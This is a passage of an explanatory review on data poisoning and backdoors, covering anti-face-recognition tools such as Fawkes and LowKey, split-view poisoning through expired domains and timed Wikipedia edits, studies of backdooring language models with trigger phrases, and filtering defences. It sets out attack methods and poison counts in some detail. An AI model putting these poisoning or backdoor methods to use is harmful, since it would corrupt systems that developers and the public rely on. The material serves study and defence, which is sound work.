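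The objection is strong when the attacker is an outsider, who would have to find out which image collection a developer uses and get hundreds or thousands of images into it. Most of the successful attacks also required control of the labels. A company that trains a small classifier on photographs submitted by its own staff is more exposed.

A supplier of training data or finished networks already has the access that an outsider lacks. Le Roux and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, since developers often buy data, training or whole networks. Employees who prepare the data or run the training are in a similar position. Those who can edit a finished network's parameters wouldn't need poison images. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) shows that they can make the network fail on chosen people, and can install several such backdoors without them interfering with one another. Checking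 the training images wouldn't reveal this tampering, so a developer who buys a finished network has to trust its supplier or test the network.

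## Can people use poisoning to avoid face recognition?

People can also use data poisoning to try to avoid being recognised by a company. By 2020, Clearview AI had copied more than 3 billion photographs from websites and built a system that identifies people in new pictures. Someone who objects can alter their photographs before posting them, though they can't change Clearview's software or control what a street camera records.

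To identify someone, a face recognition system compares their picture with a *gallery*, a collection of photographs labeled with names. In *SoK: Anti-Facial Recognition Technology*, Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021) note that many operators buy a finished extractor and build the gallery themselves, often from social media. A person's posted photographs therefore matter mainly as gallery entries. Poisoning them resembles the template attack, except that people corrupt the record of their own face and hope the system will fail to match them to it.

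### How Fawkes and LowKey alter a photograph

Suppose embeddings lie on a line. Alice's ordinary photographs are at 0, and the most similar person in the gallery, Bob, is at 4. If Alice posts only altered photographs that the extractor places at 10, the gallery stores her name at 10. An ordinary security camera picture of her is still placed at 0, where the nearest entry is Bob's. A system that returns the nearest entry would identify her as Bob, and one that requires a match within a distance of 3 would find nobody. The system can still recognize everyone else, whereas unlearnable examples make a classifier less accurate in general.

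Fawkes is a free program from the University of Chicago. As Shan, Wenger and colleagues explain in *Fawkes* (2020), it first looks for a stranger whose face is very different from the user's. It draws candidates from a public collection, averages each one's embeddings, and picks the candidate whose average is farthest from even the nearest of the user's photographs. For each photograph x, it then takes a random picture t of that stranger and searches for a small change:

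δ = the change that minimises ‖f(x + δ) − f(t)‖ + λ × max(v(δ) − ρ, 0)

Here f gives the embedding, v(δ) measures how visible the change is, and ρ is the most visible change the user will tolerate. The second term is zero within that limit, and λ sets the penalty for exceeding it. People can still recognize the user in the altered photograph, but the extractor gives it an embedding close to the stranger's.

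This is close to the feature-collision formula, but the stranger is only a reference point and needn't be in the gallery. The gallery must include other people, so that one of them is nearer to the user's real face than the user's poisoned photos are. In one test, protection succeeded 68 percent of the time when the recogniser could identify two people and more than 99 percent of the time when it could identify more than six.

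Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, do without the stranger and push each photograph away from the user's own position in whatever direction works best. Leaving out scaling factors, they choose the altered photograph x′ that maximises

average over i of [‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(x′))‖² + ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(G(x′)))‖²] − α × v(x, x′)

The average covers four extractors, because an alteration that fools all four is more likely to fool an unknown fifth. A finds, crops and straightens the face, as a real system would. G is a slight blur, which helps the alteration keep working if the developer smooths the pictures. The last term keeps x′ looking like x.

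### What the tools claimed

Shan and colleagues report that Fawkes prevented recognition at least 95 percent of the time, regardless of how the developer trained the recogniser. They also uploaded 50 altered photographs of one co-author to Microsoft Azure Face, Amazon Rekognition and the Chinese service Face++, then tested each service with 32 unaltered ones. No service recognised the co-author in any of them, but this required computing the alterations on an adversarially trained feature extractor. The ordinary version of Fawkes gave 34 percent protection against Amazon and none against Face++.

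Cherepanova and colleagues ran a larger test with photographs of 530 celebrities, altering the gallery pictures of 100 of them. The table gives the percentage of unaltered pictures of those 100 people that each service recognised, so lower figures mean better protection. In the middle row, a picture counts as recognised if the right person appeared among the 50 closest gallery images, since police often work through a list of candidates.

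| Service and measure | Gallery unaltered | Gallery altered with Fawkes | Gallery altered with LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, closest match | 93.7 | 77.5 | 0.6 |
| Amazon, 50 closest | 95.4 | 94.9 | 2.4 |
| Microsoft, closest match | 90.5 | 74.2 | 0.1 |

Fawkes did far worse here than in its developers' test on one person. LowKey was also weaker on full-size photographs. In a trial with ten people, the 50 closest matches from Amazon's system included the right person 32.5 percent of the time.

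Fawkes had passed 500,000 downloads by April 2021 and 840,000 by May 2022, but download counts don't show how many people went on to alter every photograph they posted. This matters because Fawkes's protection fell below 39 percent when more than 15 percent of the user's photographs were unaltered. LowKey's developers offered it as a website, which is easier for most people to use.

Shan and colleagues propose a second account to make up for such leaks. The user posts pictures under another name, altered so that their embeddings lie where the user's real face does. In the example, this puts a false name at 0, next to any unaltered photograph of Alice. The second account kept protection above 87 percent as long as fewer than 31 percent of the user's own pictures were unaltered, but this was tested only for a user who knew the developer's extractor.

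### Recognisers trained against the tools

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021, published at a conference in 2022), Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues examined what happens when the developer responds. They used the same celebrity collection and had one person at a time alter all of their gallery photographs, then tested the recogniser on that person's ordinary pictures. They averaged the results over 20 people.

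In the first experiment, the developer knows about the tools. Both tools are public, so the developer can run them on photographs of people it can already name. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered photographs of 265 people and trained an extractor to give the original and altered versions the same name. The training took only 500 steps of 32 pictures each, though they started from an extractor that already had adversarial training. The new extractor recognised other people who had used the tools about as well as people who hadn't.

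Training a network against a known tool is easier than ordinary adversarial training because the alterations are already in the gallery and can't change. Ordinary adversarial training has to prepare the network for an attacker who computes new alterations against the improved version.

In the second experiment, the developer knows nothing about the tools and switches to another extractor. The table gives the error rate on the protected person's ordinary pictures. The figure for the retrained extractor comes from *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, an ICLR Blogposts commentary on the paper.

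| Gallery photographs of the person | Extractor | Error, % |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | WebFace | 8 |
| Altered with Fawkes or LowKey | WebFace | 55–77 |
| Altered with Fawkes or LowKey | WebFace, retrained on altered faces | 5–8 |
| Altered with Fawkes 1.0 | Celeb1M, which Fawkes 1.0 targets | 100 |
| Half with Fawkes 0.3, half with 1.0 | Celeb1M | 6 |
| Altered with LowKey | CLIP, adapted to faces | 16 |

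The fifth row shows why updating the tool doesn't restore protection. Celeb1M resists the first version of Fawkes, so it places the older photographs correctly, and the newer ones don't stop those from being matched. A single unaltered photograph greatly reduced protection. In the example, one entry at 0 is enough to match Alice's next picture, however many others lie at 10.

Fawkes 1.0 also failed against MagFace, a face extractor from March 2021. LowKey still worked against MagFace but did much worse against CLIP, a general image network from OpenAI that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues adapted to faces. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP in the same month as LowKey, so the dates don't fit neatly with the researchers' view that the tools failed because time had passed. The results do show that a tool can fail against networks its makers didn't aim at, and users should expect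 the same with future networks. The adapted CLIP was a blend of two versions of the network, and the researchers may have chosen the proportions in light of the LowKey results, which a developer who knew nothing of LowKey couldn't have done.

Their test on ordinary objects is better evidence of whether altered pictures still fool newer networks. They altered ImageNet pictures to fool four networks available in 2015, then tested later networks on the same pictures. A network from December 2015 classified 8 percent of the altered pictures correctly, and one from October 2020 classified 57 percent correctly. Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose only from 76 to 83 percent over the same period. The test measured evasion rather than poisoning, because no network was trained on the altered pictures, but Fawkes and LowKey rely on the same kind of alteration.

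A developer can also look for the alterations. A detector trained on 25 people's photographs found 99.8 percent of the altered pictures of 20 others, with almost no false alarms. The developer could discard those pictures and keep any unaltered ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues add that the police might take a particular interest in people who try to hide.

### Why the developer moves last

These experiments support the more general argument that Alice has to choose an alteration before she posts a photograph, without knowing which extractors it will have to fool. Once somebody copies the photograph, she can't change that copy, and the developer can keep it for years and try each new extractor on it. Her face changes slowly enough that a photograph taken at 20 can still identify her at 30, so the alteration has to fool every extractor that appears in the meantime.

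Better tools can't protect photographs already in the gallery. If an extractor in 2027 resists every tool released before 2025, the developer can recognise Alice from her photographs up to 2024 and ignore the later ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore argue that the two sides are not in an arms race, where each could respond to the other's latest improvement. Many people also have unaltered photographs that were online before Fawkes existed, and no later tool can protect those.

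The order is reversed when someone disguises their face in front of a camera, because the developer has already chosen the recogniser and the person can adapt to it. Alice also usually can't test her alterations, since she has no access to the developer's system, but the developer can download her tool.

The argument doesn't prove that protection will fail by any particular date, as LowKey's success against MagFace shows. It also depends on how much the face changes, because altered photographs of a five-year-old may stop being useful for recognition before any recogniser can overcome the alterations.

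### Is temporary protection worth having?

Shan and colleagues called Fawkes a first step and never claimed it was future-proof. ICLR Blogposts replies similarly to Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, who conclude that only legislation can protect people. Laws take years and differ between countries, so a technical tool could help in the meantime.

Temporary protection is enough if the danger is short-lived. A protester may care only whether the police can identify them this month. But if the police keep the footage, they can search it again next year with a better extractor and the same gallery. Temporary protection can also leave people worse off if they post photographs they would otherwise have kept private.

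Another defence of the tools is that they make mass recognition harder, but the measured burden is small even for a large system. Wenger and colleagues, who include several of Fawkes's developers, say that such tools are meant for large systems that don't target a particular person, and would probably fail against a targeted effort, such as a private investigator's. Yet one round of retraining lets a large system defeat a tool for all its users. A developer who doesn't want to lose accuracy can keep the usual extractor and use the resistant one only when the usual one finds no confident match. In the experiments, fewer than 2 percent of unaltered pictures had to go through both.

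A tool could make retraining harder by using secret random choices for each user, so that a model trained to resist one person's alterations wouldn't resist another's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe this as an open problem and note that a developer could still wait for a better extractor.

### Tools from 2025 and 2026

Recent tools mostly address other weaknesses. *Protego* (2025) describes a mask that is computed once from a few of the user's photographs and then bent to fit the pose and expression in each new one. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) presents a method that needs only one photograph, and compares it with 29 earlier methods on ten recognition models. *AuraMask* (2026) replaces barely visible changes with filters meant to look attractive. In all three cases, the user still has to choose the alteration before posting, and the recognition system's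 developer can still change the extractor afterwards.

A different approach generates new facial content in place of the original. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) notes that early methods of this type usually replaced the whole face. This protects against better extractors, because they can't recover a face that isn't in the picture, but friends can't recognise the person either. If people can still tell who it is, some information about identity remains, and a later network might learn to use it.

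The published success rates also may not hold against real face recognition systems. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined 13 methods from 2021 to 2026, which often report protection above 90 percent. Most of the tests didn't straighten and crop the face as a real system does. Instead, they shrank the whole photograph or cropped it roughly, as the test code for Protego does. LowKey had included the proper steps in 2021, but later researchers dropped them.

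To measure the difference, they prepared the same 1,000 altered photographs both ways. The table gives the percentage that went unmatched, averaged over four recognisers that the attacker hadn't used. The last column is for alterations recomputed to account for the realistic preparation.

| Method of alteration | Whole photograph | Realistic preparation | Realistic, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
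| Standard, spread over the picture | 54.8 | 24.4 | 74.6 |
| Concentrated where it matters most | 92.9 | 86.0 | 98.2 |

Cropping the picture leaves the face about 1.28 times as large as shrinking the whole picture does, so the program combines the face's pixels differently. The standard alteration is very sensitive to such changes. On one recogniser, moving the sampling points by half an input pixel reduced its effectiveness by 55.5 percentage points.

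On three modern recognisers, the realistic preparation removed 90 to 98 percent of the standard method's protection and 20 to 69 percent of the other method's. Recomputing added 24 to 58 points on those recognisers and a commercial system. This is progress against unfamiliar networks, but these networks already existed and had not been trained on the altered photographs.

### Does old poison survive a new network?

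An attacker who hides poison in a public image collection faces much the same problem as Alice. Feature collision and gradient matching tune pixels to networks the attacker already has. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that such attacks usually failed even against unfamiliar networks of the same period, so a developer who moves to a newer design may disable the poison without knowing it was there. However, the attacker can keep their method secret, so the developer can't train against it, and the poison may only need to work in one version of a product.

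Backdoors with false labels, such as Khan and Abusager's white square, depend much less on the choice of network, because any new network trained on the same collection can learn the link between trigger and label again. Waiting for a better network therefore gives the developer little protection while the falsely labelled images stay in the collection.

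## How would poisoned images reach a real training set, and has it happened?

Nearly every experiment described so far starts with the poison already in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that most research on poisoning assumes this without asking how an attacker would get the images there.

The simplest way for an outsider to poison a training set is to publish images and wait for a developer to copy them. Large web collections usually pair each image with text from its page, so whoever publishes the image also writes its label. These collections are too large to check by hand. At one image per second, eight hours a day, one person would need almost 39 years to view the 408 million entries in LAION-400M, a popular collection. However, the attacker doesn't know which pages a developer will copy next.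 Carlini and colleagues found a way to avoid this guesswork by attacking collections that are already public.

### Buying the domains behind old links

LAION-400M, like many large image datasets, is a list of web addresses and captions without the images themselves, because storing and sharing the images would be expensive and could raise privacy or copyright problems. Each developer downloads the images from the listed addresses, sometimes years after the list came out. If a website's domain name has expired by then, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the developer receives a different image from the one the list's maintainers saw.

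To find out how many images were exposed, they looked up every domain in ten collections four times, from two data centres in both May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They then calculated what share of the images an attacker could control for $1,000 by buying the domains with the most images per dollar first. The table gives their figures for seven collections, and the last two columns are minimums.

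| Collection | Released | Entries, millions | On expired domains, % | Buyable for $1,000, % | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48 | 0.32 | 15 |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51 | 0.61 | 7 |
| VGG Face (faces) | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70 | 0.17 | 3 |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04 | 0.08 | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 10 |
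| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51 | 0.10 | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 7 |

(The paper's text gives a slightly different range for the buyable share, 0.02 to 0.79 percent.) These percentages amount to about 600 photographs in FaceScrub and more than 200,000 images in LAION-400M. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Older collections tend to have more expired domains, but new ones have them too. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could already have bought the domains hosting 0.1 percent of its images for under $1,000, because domains had been expiring during the year it took to collect the images.

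The attacker can't edit the captions or names in the list, but they can choose which entries to buy. In a face collection, they could buy an address listed under a celebrity's name and put a photograph of someone else there. The celebrity's name is then a false label, although nobody has changed it. This helps the attacker considerably, because backdoors with false labels are much more reliable than clean-label attacks.

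The attack affects only developers who download the images after the attacker has bought the domains. To count these downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each collection and logged the requests for images, without serving any poison. They counted a visitor as downloading a collection only if it requested at least 90 percent of that collection's addresses on their domains and those addresses made up at least half of its requests to the domains. By this measure, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads during the study.

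They also simulated the attack by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent, in their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose only images whose web addresses could be bought for a total of $1,000. They then trained a model on the images and captions together. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60 percent of the time. A similar attack made a filter for unsafe content flag a chosen image more than 90 percent of the time.

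### Checking that the image is still the same

The maintainers can prevent this attack by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one pixel changes the hash, so the developer can recalculate it after downloading and discard any image that doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, who then added hashes to six collections, including Conceptual Captions, LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

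Hashes help only if developers check them. PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes, but of the six most popular download programs for each, only one checked them. Three large collections released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

The check also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress them. In 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million original images in Conceptual Captions were still online, but only 1.1 million, a third of the collection, had the same hash as in 2018. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can design a poison image to have the same perceptual hash as the original. No hash can detect poisoning that happened before the maintainers collected the image.

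*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) still describes targeted attacks on LAION as fairly easy because so many of its links no longer work, but nobody seems to have repeated the count of expired domains. More domains will have expired since 2022, other buyers will have taken some of them, and some developers now check hashes, so the percentages in the table are a poor guide to how much of each collection an attacker could buy today.

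### Edits, contractors and suppliers

Carlini and colleagues describe a second attack, for sources that anyone can edit. Wikipedia publishes a copy of all its English articles twice a month and saves them in a predictable order. An attacker can estimate when it will save a particular article and make a harmful edit shortly before. The edit stays in the published copy even if a volunteer reverses it an hour later. Carlini and colleagues estimate that attackers could have poisoned 6.5 percent of the English articles this way. They made no edits themselves, and they expect Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below that figure. The attack mainly threatens language models, but some image collections include many pictures from Wikipedia articles.

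Attackers may be able to reach a biometric system's training data more directly. Employees can submit photographs for an entry system, and a phone that updates its face template may use images of whoever holds it. The contractors a developer pays to prepare data could also poison it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that attackers could get themselves hired for this work, but add that researchers have studied this possibility less than web poisoning. A hired labeller could poison the data without adding any images, by picking out photographs that already show a certain type of sunglasses and labelling them all as one person.

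Suppliers and insiders already have the access that an outsider lacks, so secrecy about the training data gives little protection against them.

### How often can outsiders reach training data?

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 71.6 percent said outsiders had no access to their training data, and only 6.6 percent said the data was public. To use a backdoor, an attacker must also be able to submit inputs to the finished system. Both conditions held for 4.7 percent of respondents.

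However, data that is closed to outsiders may still come from public sources. Among respondents with closed training data, 47.1 percent used no public data, but about 42 percent took at least 1 percent of their data from public sources, and 10 percent took more than three quarters. An attacker could tamper with the public data before a company collects it.

Ready-made models were even more common. Of the respondents, 48.1 percent took models from third parties and trained them further, while 24.3 percent used no third-party models. For many companies, a poisoned model from a supplier may therefore be more likely than a poisoned image in their own data.

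The survey also suggests that researchers often assume attackers have too much access to training data. In 20 of the 32 backdoor papers that Grosse and colleagues considered, the attacks altered between 10 and 30 percent of the training data. Few respondents drew a share in that range from public sources. Most used either very little public data or a great deal.

These figures are only a rough guide to the risk. Grosse and colleagues found their respondents through personal contacts, social media and online groups for AI workers, and it's possible that few or none of them worked on face recognition. The question was about access, but someone who can read a training set can't necessarily change it. The survey also doesn't show how carefully companies check the public data they use.

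### Does the number or the share of poison images matter?

Collecting more clean images makes an attack harder if the attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 1 percent. It doesn't help if 300 poisoned images are enough regardless of the collection's size, and a larger collection probably gives the attacker more places to put those images.

For an availability attack, the share of poisoned images matters because they have to offset the effect of all the clean ones. Clean images interfere less with a backdoor, because images without the trigger don't teach the classifier how to respond to it. The attacker only needs enough poisoned examples for the classifier to learn the backdoor rule and retain it during training.

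*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) tested this on image-text models like CLIP, which was more robust than other models to LowKey's altered photographs. These models have two networks, one that turns images into embeddings and one that does the same for captions. Training moves each image's embedding closer to its own caption's embedding and away from those of other captions. To classify a new image, the model compares it with captions such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a basketball" and picks the closest.

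To make the model mistake one chosen image for a basketball, the attacker adds copies of it with several different captions that mention basketballs. If every copy had the same caption, training could move that caption's embedding to the image's and leave the image's where it was. Using many different captions makes it easier to move the image's embedding instead.

Three poison images in a collection of 3 million caused the chosen mistake in 40 percent of attempts. In a collection of 15 million, 15 poison images did so in 20 percent of attempts. To create a backdoor, Carlini and Terzis added a small patch to different images and again captioned them for the class they wanted. With 300 such images among 3 million, the patch worked about half the time. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall noticeably in any of these tests.

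They then kept the number of poison images fixed and varied the size of the collection. With 300 poison images, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the collection had 50,000 images or 3 million. With 75, it was just as strong up to a million images but weaker at 2 and 3 million. (To save computing time, they measured how similar the patch made the embeddings of different images, rather than how often the model gave the wrong answer.)

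The reason may be forgetting, as Le Roux and colleagues suggested for their extractor backdoor. In the collection of 3 million, about one training step in 10 included the patch when there were 300 poison images, but only one in 39 did when there were 75. If this is right, the number of poison images matters most up to a point, beyond which a larger clean collection helps protect against the poisoning.

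### The study of 250 documents

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, ran a much larger test on language models in October 2025. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text, as developers normally do. Each poisoned document contained the beginning of an ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. The backdoor worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger.

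The attack worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. Larger models might need fewer examples to learn a rule, which would hide the effect of the extra clean text. To check this, Souly and colleagues trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the outcome still depended on the number of poisoned documents. In a separate test, they trained a finished model further to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the success rate.

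News reports sometimes overstate this result. For example, ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* applies it to a language model "of any size", but Souly and colleagues tested nothing above 13 billion parameters. Writing gibberish is also easy for a model to learn, and they didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that a commercial model goes through next. Another backdoor they planted slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text.

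The number of poisoned examples needed isn't always 250 either. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant a backdoor in how a 4-billion-parameter language model uses software tools. Every attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples failed, even in datasets where 750 would have been almost half of the examples, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the number of clean examples varied only from 795 to 3,181, which is too narrow a range to show what would happen in a dataset a thousand times larger.

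### Does this apply to image classifiers?

Carlini and Terzis come closest to an answer, but their model learns from captions. Nobody seems to have published the same test for an ordinary classifier trained on labelled images, so the evidence for such classifiers is indirect.

Some research suggests that very few poison images can be enough. *Checkerboard* (2026), which presents a clean-label backdoor, uses 20 poison images for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 images, and 20 for a collection of 162,770 celebrity faces, but 520 for a selection of 129,395 ImageNet pictures. The collections also differ in image size and classes, so this comparison can't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poison images or their share of the collection. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) examines when a single poison image can plant a backdoor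 in linear classifiers and some simple neural networks.

Even hundreds of poisoned images can be too few, however. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), some classifiers trained on collections with 1 percent poison, or at least 500 images, gave the attacker's answer only 40 to 70 percent of the time. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the convex polytope attack also became much less reliable in a larger training set, even though they increased the number of poison images in proportion.

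A developer shouldn't assume that a large collection is safe just because an attacker could reach only a tiny share of it. The number of poisoned images needed depends on the attack, the trigger and the way the classifier learns, so 250 may not always be enough.

### Searching for real attacks

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale image collection. They had looked for one by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions, for which they had the original images, they found one such domain, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, more than 170 million images had changed to some degree. They examined a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none looked malicious.

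This is good evidence that nobody had attacked those two collections on a large scale by buying domains before August 2022. It provides little evidence about other collections or later years, and none about poison from contractors, suppliers or insiders.

Grosse and colleagues say their earlier survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), found cases of poisoning in real use, but their later paper doesn't describe the cases or connect them with images or biometrics. Neither they nor Carlini and colleagues identify a poisoned image classifier or biometric system in deployment, though neither group tried to find every case. The two brothers who taught an iPhone to accept both their faces changed a real biometric template, but apparently not as an attack.

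Real attacks could also go undetected or unreported. A backdoored classifier can pass ordinary accuracy tests, and a company that finds one has little reason to announce it.

Criminals may also have easier options than poisoning a training set, such as injection attacks, in which a fake video replaces the camera feed. Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* reports that Chris Allgrove of Ingenium called these attacks the biometrics industry's main fear in 2026 and mentioned an online community of 45,000 users that shares instructions. Ingenium tests products against such attacks, so it benefits from concern about them.

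### Poisoning as protest

Some people have openly tried to poison image collections. After the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, artists who objected to its use of their work uploaded pictures with the words "NoAI" to the portfolio site ArtStation. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* cites this as proof that poisoning of image generators is no longer only an academic idea. The protest shows that people are willing to try, but not that any developer trained on the pictures or that a model got worse.

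*Nightshade* (2023) gives artists a more precise method, which alters images so that a generator trained on them produces the wrong pictures for particular words in a prompt. Unlike Fawkes, which is meant to protect the person in the photograph, Nightshade is meant to make unlicensed images risky to use and so push developers to pay for their data. Because it targets generators, even widespread use would not be evidence of an attack on a classifier or a face-recognition system.

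The clearest example of an organised campaign involves text. ExecutiveGov describes attempts by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, to get AI models to repeat propaganda. Follow-up research found that popular chatbots cite domains linked to the network. But many chatbots search the web while they answer, so a citation doesn't show that the propaganda changed the model during training.

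### Official guidance and law

In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies in the US and abroad published an information sheet on AI data security. It treats data as part of an AI system's supply chain, and advises developers to track where their data comes from and to use hashes to detect changes. The advice is well suited to countering the expired-domain attack, but it isn't binding.

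The European Union's AI Act is binding, and Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change how they behave. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and of ready-made models used in training. The article doesn't specify a poisoning rate that a system must withstand or a test that it must pass.

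An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so Article 15(5) does not apply to them yet. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. The listed uses include remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, but not systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be. A phone that unlocks for its owner would therefore normally not be covered.

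## Which defences work, and what can be proved?

A developer can search for poison images and delete them before training, or train in a way that limits how much a few images can affect the result. Deleting images takes little computation and usually preserves accuracy, but an attacker who knows the filter can design poison to pass it. Limiting each image's influence can provide a certificate, which is a proof that poisoning within a stated limit will not change a given answer. So far, training that provides certificates has greatly reduced accuracy on all but the easiest image collections.

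### Filtering out unusual images

Some detectors suit only one setting. Examples are the check on the direction of template updates, the searches for triggers on faces, and the comparison with an older copy of a model. Other filters work on any labelled collection of images. The simplest of these look for unusual images, on the assumption that a poison image just like the clean ones would hardly change the classifier.

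Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) examined five such filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Each filter scores every training example and deletes the highest-scoring ones, for instance the top 5 percent of each class. One filter uses an example's distance from its class mean, and another measures that distance only along the line between the two class means. The other three use the example's loss under a model trained on all the data, how much of the example lies outside the main directions in which the data vary, and its distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour.

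For images, distances between pixels are a poor guide. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) describes a filter that works in feature space. The developer first trains a network on the whole collection, poison included. As *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) explains, the program then takes each label in turn and averages the embeddings of all the images that carry it. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation in a table of numbers, to score each image:

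score(x) = ((f(x) − m) · v)²

Here f(x) is the image's embedding, m is the average embedding for its label, and v is the direction in which the embeddings with that label vary most. The program deletes the images with the highest scores, and the developer trains a new network on the rest.

Suppose 10 of the 100 images labelled "dog" are poisoned. The clean embeddings have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the trigger shifts the poisoned embeddings by 6 along one direction. The variance along that direction is then 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 6² = 4.24, so v points along it. The poisoned images score about 30 on average and the clean ones about 1.4. If the trigger shifts the embeddings by only 1, the variance along that direction is 1.09, and ordinary differences between dogs could easily produce more variance in another direction. The filter therefore works only when the poisoned embeddings are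 far from the clean ones and the poisoned images make up a fair share of their class.

In the 2018 experiments, the filter removed many, and often all, of the poison images. After retraining, the error rate on images with the trigger was within 1 percent of the rate for a network trained on clean data. Those backdoors used visible triggers and false labels. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of the filter against clean-label poison, whose embeddings lie among those of ordinary images. Although the filter was given the class that contained the 100 poison images and could flag 135 images, it found no poison for most pairs of classes and almost half in its best result.

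### Comparing images with a few verified examples

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, assume that an expert has already checked a few images and found poison among them. In their main tests on CIFAR-10, the expert has verified 22 images from the poisoned training set: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poison images.

A network trained on a different collection, CIFAR-100, turns every image into an embedding. For each unchecked image i, the program estimates

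P(poison) = Σⱼ exp(τ × simᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ × simᵢⱼ)

The sums run over the 22 verified images. simᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between image i and verified image j, and gⱼ is 1 if image j is poison and 0 if it is clean. The number τ controls how much more weight the most similar images get. The program deletes image i if the estimate is at least 0.5.

Because only two of the 22 are poison, an image has to resemble them clearly better than it resembles the clean ones. If it is equally similar to both poison images and equally similar to all 20 clean ones, the program deletes it once exp(τ × difference) reaches 10. With τ at 13, that takes a difference in cosine similarity of about 0.18. (Han and colleagues give τ as about 13 in one table and 3.5 in another for what seems to be the same network. At 3.5, the difference would have to be 0.65.)

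SAGE was tested against feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching, with 500 poison images among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and 20 trials per setting. It found at least 480 of the 500 on average and deleted between 769 and 995 images in total, less than 2 percent of the training set. The attacks then succeeded in at most one of the 20 trials. Without a defence, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching succeeded in 75 to 100 percent of trials and feature collision in 15 to 35 percent. On TinyImageNet, SAGE found only about half of the poison images, and the success rate of Bullseye Polytope fell from 30 to 10 percent.

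The number of poison images a filter finds is better evidence of how well it works than the attack's success rate. In one gradient-matching test, a rival filter called Deep k-NN, which deletes images whose labels disagree with those of their neighbours, found only 19 of the 500 poison images, yet the attack's success rate fell from 75 to 10 percent. The network's accuracy also fell from 94.9 to 89.7 percent, although the filter had deleted only about 200 images. Something besides the filtering, perhaps a difference in the training, probably caused both drops.

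Han and colleagues also tested four clean-label backdoors, each of which poisoned 10 percent of one class, equal to 1 percent of the collection. The table gives the percentage of triggered images that were classified as the attacker's chosen class. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups in feature space and deletes the smaller one. SPECTRE, a relative of spectral signatures, first rescales the embeddings to make unusual directions stand out. FLARE compares signals from all the network's layers.

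| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2 | 4.3 | 12.4 | 13.1 | 4.5 |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 27.2 | 7.0 |
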